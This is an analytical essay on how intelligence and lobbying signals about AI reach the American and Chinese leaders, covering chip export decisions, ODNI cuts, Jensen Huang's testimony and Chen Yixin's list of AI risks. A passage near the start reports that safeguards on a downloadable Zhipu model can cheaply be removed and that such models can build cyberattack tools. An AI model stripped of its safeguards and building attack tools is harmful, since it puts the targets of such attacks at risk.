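The House Homeland Security Committee concluded in November that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity. Its main example is a newer Zhipu model. In September an American developer reported that this model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. By that comparison the lag is still about five months, only slightly less than six. More worrying, anyone can download the Zhipu model and, by the committee's estimate, remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

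The best estimate of China's lag in general ability in mid-2026 is six to eight months, with a somewhat shorter lag for the cyber skills of Z.ai's models. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could stretch the lag to as much as nine months.

CAISI reports what a model can do and how easily people can misuse it. None of these figures shows what China intends to do with AI, and CAISI doesn't claim otherwise. The House committees go further, calling the release of open-weight models a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. They cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence," as well as state support for developers that lose money. They introduce the argument by saying that the United States "has seen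 this movie before" with Huawei's telephone equipment and DJI's drones.

Politicians reasoned from published plans, costly behavior and a vivid memory, while technical staff kept to measurements. This is close to what the selective attention thesis predicts, but it isn't strong evidence for the thesis, because CAISI's job is to test models and nobody asked it for an opinion on Beijing's aims. The committees' conclusion is also less certain than their evidence of state support, because a company that trails the leaders has a good commercial reason to give its model away: it can win users who would otherwise pay an American competitor.

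### The reorganizations of 2025 and 2026

Congress created ODNI in 2004 to make agencies share what they knew and reconcile their conclusions. According to Lawfare, several of its first leaders thought its creation was influenced by both the failure to prevent the September 11 attacks and the false judgment that Iraq had stockpiles of banned weapons. The administration has been shrinking the office since 2025.

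In 2025 Gabbard fired two top intelligence officials and decided to move the National Intelligence Council from the CIA to ODNI, according to iNFOnews.ca's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials*. That August she announced deeper cuts to ODNI, whose staff had already fallen from nearly 2,000 when she took over to about 1,500. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that about 1,300 would remain. She closed the Strategic Futures Group, which studied long-term trends, and the External Research Council. In a fact sheet, ODNI accused both of "injecting partisan priorities into intelligence products." The National Intelligence Council took on some of the work of centers that had specialized in cyber threats, foreign influence and weapons proliferation.

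The pressure increased in June 2026, when Bill Pulte became acting director. People close to the president told the Washington Examiner that he would use Pulte's short tenure to all but eliminate the office (*Inside Trump's plan to tear down ODNI*, 2026). Pulte later announced that he had cut the staff by about 30 percent within weeks. *Estimating the estimators* (intelligencehistory) notes that the *New York Times* doubted how many of those cuts had happened. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the official who oversaw the National Intelligence Council was on administrative leave. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst who had worked in Trump's White House, told the paper that ODNI seemed to be "a fat target to punish the 'deep state.'"

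The council prepares both the annual assessments and the National Intelligence Estimates, which Yarhi-Milo used for her American cases. With fewer experienced analysts, it may rely more on the evidence that is easiest to obtain, which for Chinese AI means published plans and CAISI's scores. The 2027 assessment will be the first written after the 2026 cuts.

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment compared the strengths and weaknesses of the United States and its rivals over many years, whereas intelligence agencies study foreign countries and by custom leave American forces to others. The office had only a dozen or so staff and a research budget of about $20 million, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that credited it with foreseeing China's military challenge decades in advance. On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed and all its employees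 reassigned, in a memo obtained by Breaking Defense (*Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025).

The fate of the Office of Net Assessment is unclear, though people often describe it as abolished. On the day of the memo, a Pentagon spokesman told Bertuca (2025), in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, that the office would be rebuilt to match the department's strategic priorities. The encyclopedia article *Office of Net Assessment* cites a *Washington Post* report from that October with a headline saying that Hegseth had restored and downgraded it. In July 2026, the Department of Defense's (2026) official list of leaders still had Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions." These accounts are compatible if the office survives without a director of its former rank.

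Lawmakers have proposed shrinking ODNI while asking the government for more information about Chinese AI. In June 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced a bill to limit ODNI's full-time staff to 650, according to Defense One (2025). In November 2026 the House committees recommended that the government find out which Chinese models American organizations are running and share more information about the threats they pose. The law already requires the annual threat report, so ODNI will have to write the next one.

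## How AI signals reach the American president

American intelligence officers prepare material on Chinese AI for the president, but they compete for his attention with cabinet secretaries, company executives, donors and television. The public now knows far more about the role of Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, than about the other channels. On 1 December 2026 Huang answered House leaders' questions under oath about his dealings with President Trump, and three days later two committees published the 253-page transcript. Trump's intelligence briefers have given no such public testimony, so Huang may look more influential than he was.

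### The formal route

The President's Daily Brief is a classified summary that ODNI, the CIA and other agencies produce every day, and an officer is usually on hand to present it. A president can study it, have someone talk him through it or ignore it. Because its contents are secret, outsiders don't know how often it has covered Chinese AI or what Trump thought of any coverage, so they can't compare the number of briefings on Chinese chips with Huang's count of phone calls.

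There is some evidence that intelligence moves around the government less freely than it used to. Eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter told Banco and Landay (2026), in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, that sharing with Congress and between federal agencies had slowed during Trump's second term and had at times stopped. This doesn't establish that Trump himself receives less intelligence, but a Treasury or Commerce official writing a paper for him may have less to draw on.

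The National Security Council brings the president together with the vice president and the secretaries of state, defense, energy and the treasury, and its staff prepares the choices they discuss. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does much of the detailed work on chips, writing the export rules and issuing licenses. When a company applies for a license, BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. If they disagree, the case can go through two interagency committees to a board of cabinet secretaries, and a department that still objects can appeal to the president. A president who receives such an appeal should see several departments' arguments, including those for refusing the license.

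Information can also fail to reach the president. Insiders told CBS News that cases about smuggled Nvidia chips "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI instead (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dismissed the report as fake news. If the insiders are right, officials with direct evidence that American chips were reaching China illegally could not rely on their own department to pass it on.

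### Calls, gifts and television

Huang named Trump and Lutnick as his two main contacts in the administration, according to *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026). He said he spoke with Trump a handful of times over a year, generally by phone. Other Nvidia employees usually joined his in-person meetings, but he generally took Trump's calls in private. He rarely exchanged texts with the president and never emailed him.

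Even a handful of calls can influence the president, because vivid information doesn't need repetition to be effective. Chamberlain, for example, met Hitler only three times. A call from the head of the world's leading AI chipmaker is more personal and concrete than a license file, and departments that disagree are not on the call.

Huang was well placed to inform Trump about the Chinese chip market, but much less so about Beijing's intentions. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) highlights passages in which, by its summary, Huang did not know what kind of security clearance he had and knew nothing about China's Ministry of State Security. The committee's chairman, a critic, chose the passages, but they are still a reason to separate Huang's expertise on Chinese customers from any opinion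 he may have offered about the Chinese state.

Lawmakers also wanted to know whether Chinese interests had reached Trump through Huang. He had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company under investigation for smuggling chips to China. American officials say she had contact with Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang testified that she never asked him to oppose export controls and that the two never discussed his conversations with Trump. He acknowledged direct contact with senior Chinese officials but said they had not asked him to lobby Trump either. A Justice Department official told *Newsweek* that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

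Donations are another channel. Nvidia gave $25 million toward Trump's White House ballroom, and Huang said that someone at the White House, though not Trump, had asked for the money. NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) reports that the administration decided a month later to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Huang denied any connection. The timing looks bad but doesn't show whether the donation bought the decision, and the government opened the same route to comparable chips from Nvidia's rival AMD. The donation might also have bought something smaller, such as a returned phone call.

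Advisers have easier access to the president than any executive does. David Sacks, a technology investor who became Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, argued publicly that barring American chip sales to China would hand that market to Huawei, Nvidia's main competitor there. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made much the same case. If Trump came to share this view, it would be hard to tell whether Sacks or Huang had persuaded him, or whether he had reached it on his own.

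Much less is known about television as a source. After Huang's public Senate hearing on 3 December, Trump told Fox News that he had seen nothing criminal in the testimony, and that his assessment rested largely on the hearing and some additional information. He seems to have formed this view largely from a broadcast event, while his Justice Department had access to much more. But the view concerned Huang's conduct, so it doesn't show that Trump learns about Chinese AI the same way.

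### From the H20 to the H200

The Biden administration began requiring licenses for exports of certain advanced chips to China in 2022, and Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that complied with the rules, including the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration barred Nvidia from shipping the H20 to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government would let it sell the chip there again. Nvidia and AMD then agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of such chips to China.

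Members of Congress objected at once. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, told the Associated Press that export controls "aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either." The intelligence agencies' advice on this decision is not public, nor is their advice before the larger one that followed.

That decision concerned the H200, a much more powerful chip. Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025. Afterward, he said they had discussed China's purchases of American chips but not Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds.

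Trump and Huang had settled that percentage between themselves. Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, quotes Huang as saying that Trump first asked for 50 percent, Huang suggested 15, and Trump decided on 25. Huang told the committees that Trump saw the sales as an "opportunity for the United States." Huang himself argued that American industry should be able to compete in China, a market he valued at about $100 billion a year.

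Trump's public reasons were similar. In his December announcement, he promised benefits for American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, and conditions to protect national security. He called the payment a tariff. None of these reasons is a judgment about what China intends to do with AI, so the episode is limited evidence for or against the selective attention thesis. Trump may have thought Beijing's aims were harmless, thought they were hostile but the H200 was too weak to matter, or given Beijing's aims little thought.

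Under the formal process, officials consider a disputed license before it may reach the president. In this case, the president settled the main terms with the seller before the officials acted. In January 2026, BIS issued a rule providing for case-by-case review of applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, subject to security and supply requirements.

From December 2025 through May 2026, the Commerce Department approved shipments of about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Nearly 580,000 of these were H200s. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The House Foreign Affairs Committee pointed out that the Pentagon had designated Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies. The figures cover only approvals and don't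 show how many chips arrived.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS filed the rule requiring licenses for data centers that give Chinese companies remote access to American chips, and it took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States can still supply their own operations in those five countries if the exporter reports the transaction.

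In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is unusual, because agencies normally present their rules as their own work. The wording suggests either that officials elsewhere had taken over chip policy from Lutnick's department or that the department wanted industry to blame someone else. In either case, the decision came through formal channels, but the announcement does not indicate what Trump read or heard before it.

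Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive about three days before BIS announced the rule, and the board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump intervened. His absence probably doesn't explain why the security officials won, because they could hardly have written such a detailed rule in three days, and Huang had not lost touch with the president. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that he later told senators Trump had called him twice during his absence. Vice President JD Vance offered to have administration officials assure Nvidia's board that Huang's return posed no national security risk.

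Trump's tone differed from that of the rule his administration had just issued. On 1 December he played down the curbs on Blackwell exports and said of Huang, "We have to let him get back to business," according to *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026). Three days later he told Fox News that the country had to protect its brilliant people because it had too few of them. These judgments about a person he knows fit the idea that leaders rely on personal impressions, although the person is an American businessman, not the leader of a rival state.

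At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang told Tim Scott, the chairman of the Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgment that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. Huang maintained that the company had followed the law. In his House interview, he had said that the long supply chain from chip to data center had too many places where chips could leak out.

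The public record doesn't show whether Huang and Trump discussed chip smuggling in their private calls. If Huang had expressed doubt about it or played it down, Trump would have had a poor idea of how many chips China was getting.

### Money, bargaining or dependence

Personal access is only one explanation for Trump's decisions, and it has serious competition.

Revenue is the simplest alternative. If Chinese companies bought all 580,000 approved H200s at an assumed price of $30,000 each, sales would total $17.4 billion and the government's 25 percent share would be about $4.4 billion. That share would be $8.7 billion at Trump's opening demand of 50 percent and about $2.6 billion at Huang's counteroffer of 15 percent. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so even $8.7 billion would cover only about half a day of spending. A president may still value a payment he can announce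 as a victory. Trump has also shown a broader interest in Nvidia's finances, saying in early December that he had thought about having the government take a stake in the company.

Trade bargaining would explain the timing. The H20 ban came during the tariff war of spring 2025, and the H200 decision came soon after the October summit. On this view, chips are something to give Beijing in exchange for other things. But bargaining would also explain the November 2026 rule, as pressure before the next round of talks. If looser controls count as concessions and tighter ones as leverage, hardly any decision could be evidence against this explanation. Evidence for it would have to include what Trump asked for in return.

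The argument about dependence is more strategic. If Chinese developers build on American chips, they have less reason to buy from Huawei, and Washington keeps some power over them. Lutnick defended the H20 sales on television in July 2025 by saying the government wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Someone who believes China's intentions are hostile could accept this argument, and might hold it more firmly for that reason. The argument also explains why Washington would sell the H200 but not Blackwell, since a customer can depend on a good chip without having the best one.

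The 25 percent fee fits this strategy badly. If Nvidia passes any of it on to buyers, American chips become more expensive and Huawei's more attractive, so a government interested only in Chinese dependence would not charge it. The November rule is also hard to reconcile with the strategy, because Chinese companies that rent American chips in Malaysia depend on American technology at least as much as those that own them.

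The table compares the decisions with what each explanation would lead one to expect.

| Decision | Huang's access to Trump | Revenue | Trade bargaining | Keeping China dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 barred, April 2025 | Does not fit; Nvidia wanted the sales | Does not fit | Fits, as pressure | Does not fit |
| H20 allowed for 15 percent, summer 2025 | Fits | Fits | Fits, as a concession | Fits, apart from the fee |
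| H200 allowed for 25 percent, December 2025 | Fits | Fits | Fits, as a concession | Fits, apart from the fee |
| Blackwell withheld | Does not fit | Does not fit; Huang would accept the same fee | Fits, as something to offer later | Fits |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Unclear; Huang had just resigned | Does not fit | Fits, as pressure | Does not fit |

The official reason for the controls was concern about Chinese military and intelligence uses, which explains the restrictive decisions well but the permissive ones badly. The most plausible account is that Trump was willing to allow chip sales for a price, Huang helped persuade him to allow them and bargained the price down, and officials worried about security kept some limits in place. Huang's access to Trump probably mattered most for the terms. The evidence that it determined the policy is weaker, because Trump had other reasons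 to allow sales and the best chips still could not be sold to China.

The capabilities thesis explains Trump poorly. A leader who inferred hostile intentions from a rival's growing computing power would be unlikely to approve hundreds of thousands of additional chips for that rival. Unlike Carter or Reagan, however, Trump was deciding what to sell, and a leader can do that without reaching a conclusion about the rival's intentions. There is also little evidence for the behavior thesis, since Trump did not cite a costly Chinese action among his stated reasons for the H200 sales.

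### AI companies as informants

Government analysts depend on companies for some of what they know about Chinese AI. Chinese developers allegedly used accounts on American companies' servers to copy American models, so those companies saw the traffic first and decided what to report. Companies also test Chinese models as soon as they appear, and the House Homeland Security Committee took its main example of Chinese cyber skills from one such test.

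Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, shows how the same companies invoke China when they lobby the government. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that it faced "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030." Google wrote in its own submission that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Abiri, a law professor in China at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that such rhetoric serves companies that want freedom from oversight. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has called for measures to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals.

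A claim can be true even if the company making it stands to gain, and a developer that reports stolen model outputs may be the only party able to detect the theft. The larger problem is that a president may hear the same claim from several sources and mistake repetition for confirmation. For example, OpenAI's submission and the American intelligence assessments both give the date 2030. The assessments took it from China's 2017 plan, and OpenAI may well have done the same.

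Counting the same evidence more than once can cause a large error. Suppose a president begins with even odds that China seeks dominance through AI, and one report citing the plan justifies doubling those odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67 percent. A second report based on the same plan adds no new evidence, but if he treats it as independent, he doubles the odds again to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. A third such report, counted the same way, takes him to 89 percent.

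Disagreement among companies offers some protection against self-interested claims. Nvidia profits from selling chips to Chinese developers and has a reason to describe China as a market, while OpenAI and Google compete with those developers and have a reason to describe it as a threat. A claim deserves more trust when it hurts the company making it. Huang's admission about smuggling is an example, although he made it only after months of reporting and with an investigation under way. CAISI's tests are a better check on claims about capabilities, but not on claims about intentions. Outside scholars disagree with OpenAI about China's intentions. Rendall and colleagues, for example, think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

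### Congress as a separate audience

Congress reads signals about Chinese AI for itself. It created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission to advise it on the rivalry. In 2024, the year before Trump returned to office, the commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the ban did not become law. Its supporters had warned that the United States could lose to China without it.

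Committees can also publish information that the administration would rather withhold. On the day the November rule took effect, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish the license records for chips going to China (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Two weeks later, Mast and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, called for export control legislation before the end of the year.

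Members of both parties now describe the chips as part of a contest. Scott told the hearing that the race to control machine intelligence would have a winner (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wants to rein in AI development, but she said she had never met an American who thought the Chinese military should be able to use American AI against the United States. Trump also uses the language of the race, and Rendall and colleagues quote him as declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet he and his critics in Congress drew different conclusions about the H200, so shared language is a poor guide to what American politicians will do about chips. An observer in Beijing would have learned more about American policy in 2026 from the license records than from the speeches.

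### What the records could add

Reporters and congressional investigators have established who spoke with Trump, roughly how often, in what order the decisions came, and what he said about them. They have shown that the fee resulted from a personal negotiation. They cannot show whether Trump would have approved the H200 without Huang's calls, because that depends on what he already thought.

Huang's testimony is a poor substitute for notes made at the time. He answered "I do not recall" 138 times, and before the interview the White House advised his lawyers to be careful about what he disclosed. He was also describing his own influence and had reason to make his contacts with Trump sound proper and ordinary, while the lawmakers who questioned him had an equally clear reason to make those contacts sound sinister.

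Yarhi-Milo could trace Carter's opinions because Brzezinski wrote to the president every week and Carter kept a diary. A similar study of Trump would need dated evidence of his view of China before and after a call with Huang, and the Daily Brief articles and National Security Council papers he received in the same weeks. If the papers warned about Chinese military use of the chips and Trump replied with Huang's arguments, that would be strong evidence that personal contact had influenced him. If Trump had already decided in October to sell, before the bargaining over the H200 began, the calls would explain little about the decision except the price.

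Under the Presidential Records Act, the public generally cannot request a president's papers until five years after he leaves office, which for Trump's current term means January 2034. Classified documents usually take much longer to be released, and some evidence may never become public. Huang testified that he routinely deletes messages and could not recall whether he had deleted those he exchanged with Trump and Lutnick, so the only surviving copies may be on the two men's phones.

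## How AI signals reach China's leaders

Historians will probably wait even longer for Xi Jinping's papers than for Trump's. The Chinese Communist Party did not publish its daily chronicle of Mao Zedong's years in power until 2013, 37 years after he died. For now, outsiders have official summaries of Xi's meetings, articles by his ministers, and the publications of institutes that work for the government. From these, they can infer who is in a position to tell Xi about American AI, but rarely what anyone has told him.

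### Lectures and executives

The Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials, holds regular study sessions where an expert lectures and then Xi speaks. At least two have been about AI. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured in October 2018 on the state of the technology and where it was heading. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured in April 2025 at a session on developing and regulating AI.

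Xinhua, the state news agency, published summaries of Xi's remarks but not the lectures. In 2018 Xi called AI a strategic technology that would drive progress in other industries, and told officials to keep its core technologies under Chinese control. In 2025 he acknowledged China was still weak in basic theory and core technologies, told his colleagues to recognize the gaps, and asked for systems to monitor the technology and give early warning of its risks. Xi's staff probably drafted these remarks in advance, so they are poor evidence that either lecturer changed Xi's mind. But they show that the Politburo had heard about China's weaknesses.

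Xi also meets technology executives. In February 2025 he held a televised symposium with private business leaders, including Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, who spoke, and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek. An executive speaking to Xi in front of other executives and officials has less room to persuade him than Jensen Huang had in his private calls with Trump. Xi may also talk with executives privately, but there is no Chinese equivalent of Huang's testimony to reveal those conversations.

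Chinese executives also have products to sell. In June 2026 Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, called Anthropic's Claude Mythos model the "cyber nuclear weapon" of the AI era and pitched his company's system as part of China's answer, according to Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026). Nobody has shown that an official repeated the phrase to Xi, but one who did would be describing a measurable capability with a vivid image and passing on a sales argument.

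### Ministries, soldiers and institutes

The party created the Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023 to direct science policy across the government, with the Ministry of Science and Technology doing its staff work. The commission publicizes little of what it does. Several ministries have their own view of the United States, and each could tell Xi something different about the same American rule. The Foreign Ministry receives embassy cables, the Commerce Ministry responds to American export controls, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees many of the companies those controls affect.

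China's state media also gather intelligence for its leaders. Xinhua reporters write restricted bulletins, known as internal reference reports, on matters that officials consider too sensitive to publish. Leaders sometimes write instructions in the margins, and ministries must act on them. The practice is well known, but any bulletins Xi reads about American AI are secret.

The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, under the science ministry, has collected and analyzed foreign technical literature since the 1950s. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations studies foreign governments, and Western researchers regard it as an arm of the Ministry of State Security. Experts also have a formal route to the leadership through the government's national advisory committee on AI strategy. At a conference in June, one committee member, the engineer Zhao Chunjiang,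 proposed a five-layer technical defense against AI risks (Zhu, 2026, *赵春江：面对人工智能背景下安全新变化，应搭建五层技术防御体系*), though his speech was about securing AI systems, not about American plans.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) reveals some of its interests in the requests for proposals it publishes. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* analyzes such requests and finds them surprisingly explicit about sensitive work, including tools for generating and detecting deepfakes. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that officers were experimenting. The requests are good evidence of what the PLA wants to buy, but they don't show what its generals tell Xi about American forces.

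The table separates what is on the public record from what outsiders infer.

| Route | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo study sessions | Topics, lecturers and summaries of Xi's remarks | That a lecture changed what Xi thought |
| Meetings with executives | Who attended, and some of what they said | Private advice about American companies |
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Its creation and formal duties | What it reports about American AI |
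| Foreign, commerce and industry ministries | Their duties and public statements | How each explains American policy to Xi |
| Ministry of State Security | Its minister's articles | That its secret reports have the same priorities |
| Military | Published procurement requests | That these reflect what officers tell the Central Military Commission |
| State media's internal reports | The system, and leaders' habit of writing instructions on reports | Which reports on AI reach Xi |
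| Research institutes and advisers | Publications, speeches and memberships | Which of their papers leaders read |

### Chen Yixin's warning

The Ministry of State Security spies abroad, hunts foreign spies in China and watches for threats to the party's rule. Greitens (2025) describes it as more visible and prominent under Xi, apparently because its political influence has grown. Its minister, Chen Yixin, worked for Xi in Zhejiang province in the 2000s. In an article about the ministry's plans to 2030, Chen wrote that the ministry must be technologically driven and politically loyal, according to StratNews Global's *China's Intelligence Chief Outlines Hardline Five-Year Security Plan*.

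On 13 September 2026, Chen published an article on AI in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. The article listed six risks, which JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces at length. The last column of this table is an estimate of which agencies know most about each subject.

| Risk, in Chen's order | What Chen cited | Agencies with the most expertise |
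|---|---|---|
| Political security | More than 500 million Chinese users of AI; deepfakes and automated accounts spreading rumors | State Security and the internet regulator |
| Cyberattacks | Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | State Security and the military |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign agencies' data mining; Chinese users who give sensitive data to foreign AI products | State Security |
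| Unequal development of technology | Entity lists, export controls and closed models | Commerce and industry ministries |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and outdated laws | Civilian regulators |
| Warfare | Military uses of AI in the US-Israeli war with Iran | The military |

The first item attracted the most attention abroad. Chen wrote that hostile forces were using cheap AI-generated material to wage "cognitive warfare" against China, or efforts to change what its people believe. He did not identify these forces. He named the two American models in the second item, but Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that he never accused anyone of using them against China. He was concerned about what such models made possible.

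VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, puts too much weight on one minister's warning in concluding that China's leaders worry most about AI turning against the regime and are fairly relaxed about rogue AI. The day after Chen's article appeared, the internet regulator released a new version of its AI governance framework. Martin reports that it focuses on autonomous agents and robots and names loss of control as a core risk. At the World AI Conference in July, Xi himself had asked how people should get along with machines that think, and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. People's Daily's *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (2026) quotes both questions.

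### Does the warning fit the theory?

Chen's list begins with ideology, which is consistent with Yarhi-Milo's organizational expertise hypothesis that intelligence agencies focus on what they know best. The analysts she studied counted missiles, but the Ministry of State Security has spent decades looking for subversion, so it should notice AI that can produce political rumors. The first three items on the list all fall within the ministry's normal work, and the two statistics in the first item measure how much Chinese people use AI rather than how much computing power Americans have.

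The warning is still weak support for the hypothesis. Every Chinese minister has a duty to protect the party's rule, so a minister from another department might also have put it first. The ministry's responsibilities are also so broad that almost any list of dangers would overlap with them. And half of Chen's list covered trade, regulation and war, which are well outside those responsibilities.

Comparing agencies helps test the hypothesis, but the results are mixed. On 1 September, twelve days before Chen's article, an official from the internet regulator's cybersecurity bureau presented a separate list of five AI risks, according to Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Because the regulator also censors the Chinese internet, a simple version of the hypothesis predicts that the list would center on political rumors, as Chen's article did, but it centered on autonomous systems.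 The hypothesis could still hold if the cybersecurity bureau has its own expertise, but researchers would then have to specify each bureau's relevant expertise before looking at the documents.

In an earlier article for the same magazine, Chen had already warned of AI-driven cognitive warfare and called online rumors the most prevalent hazard, as Liu reported in *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*. The worry about political security therefore predates the American models of 2026. But in September 2025 he called foreign suppression of China's technology industry the greatest external risk to its cybersecurity, according to Jiang's *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (2025). In April 2026 he turned to military AI in *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal, as MLex reported in *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry*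 (2026). A fixed organizational expertise doesn't easily explain these changes of emphasis, which probably owe more to each article's subject and to recent events.

Chen's article does not contradict the selective attention thesis, but it is a weak test of it, mainly because Chen was listing dangers. Yarhi-Milo studied how observers work out what an adversary intends, whereas Chen assumed that "hostile forces" were hostile and described what AI would let them do. Someone who already believes the United States is hostile will find the two American models frightening, but the models are not the reason for the belief.

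An article from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations comes closer to an inference about intentions. Citing the risk of misuse, Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos to a group that included the American and British governments and several large companies. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026), an official at the institutes, interpreted this as an attempt to preserve technological leadership by creating an exclusive club. Li treated an American company's behavior as part of a Western strategy, as specialists in international politics might be expected to do. However, Li was writing in English for foreign readers, and the article may not reflect the arguments that the institutes make to Chinese leaders.

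### How institutions shape what a leader hears

Yarhi-Milo's theory is about which evidence people notice. The political scientist Tyler Jost, in *Bureaucracies at War*, asks whether good evidence reaches the leader at all. Mastro explains that he sorts national security institutions by how well leaders can search for information and how much of it the agencies share. Three of his types matter here:

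- In integrated institutions, diplomats, officers and intelligence officials all have access to the leader and can challenge one another's reports.
- In siloed institutions, each agency reports to the leader but knows little about what the others are reporting.
- In fragmented institutions, the leader shuts most agencies out of decisions, and officials learn that candor is dangerous.

Integrated institutions give leaders the best information, but well-informed officials who talk to one another can also embarrass a leader or even organize a coup. Jost argues that leaders who fear their officials give up some information in return for safety. In the interview *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, he told ChinaTalk that the worst combination is a leader who fears the bureaucracy and cares mainly about domestic politics, because that leader has little reason to listen to foreign policy experts.

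Jost also told ChinaTalk that officials who are afraid try to find out what the boss thinks, then look for evidence that confirms it. If they can't find any, Jost said, they write something bland enough to be safe whatever happens.

A clever leader could ignore such reports, but Jost doubts that many do, because people enjoy being told they are right. A leader who takes them seriously can badly misjudge a rival. Suppose honest analysts report that a rival is hostile 80 percent of the time when it is, and 20 percent of the time when it isn't. Their report of hostility multiplies the odds that the rival is hostile by four, so a leader who starts at 50 percent should move to 80. If frightened analysts report hostility in either case, their report provides no information, and the leader should stay at 50 percent. A leader who mistakes three frightened ministries for honest and independent ones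 will multiply the odds by four three times and end up above 98 percent.

### Jost's evidence from China

Jost coded the institutions of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015 and found that leaders with integrated institutions achieved their aims in international crises more often. *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* (Jost 2023) examined China's crises between 1949 and 2012 and found that institutions help explain most of the country's miscalculations.

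Two crises under Mao are especially useful to compare because they involve the same leader. In the spring of 1962, Chinese intelligence learned that Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of Taiwan, was preparing to attack the mainland. Mao held a series of meetings where diplomats and officers spoke fairly freely. The diplomats suspected that Chiang was acting without American support, and they asked the Americans through a channel in Warsaw. President Kennedy personally approved the reassuring reply. Jost found the American and Chinese cables, and the Chinese distribution list included Mao, senior Politburo members and the intelligence service. Mao mobilized troops publicly but did not use force.

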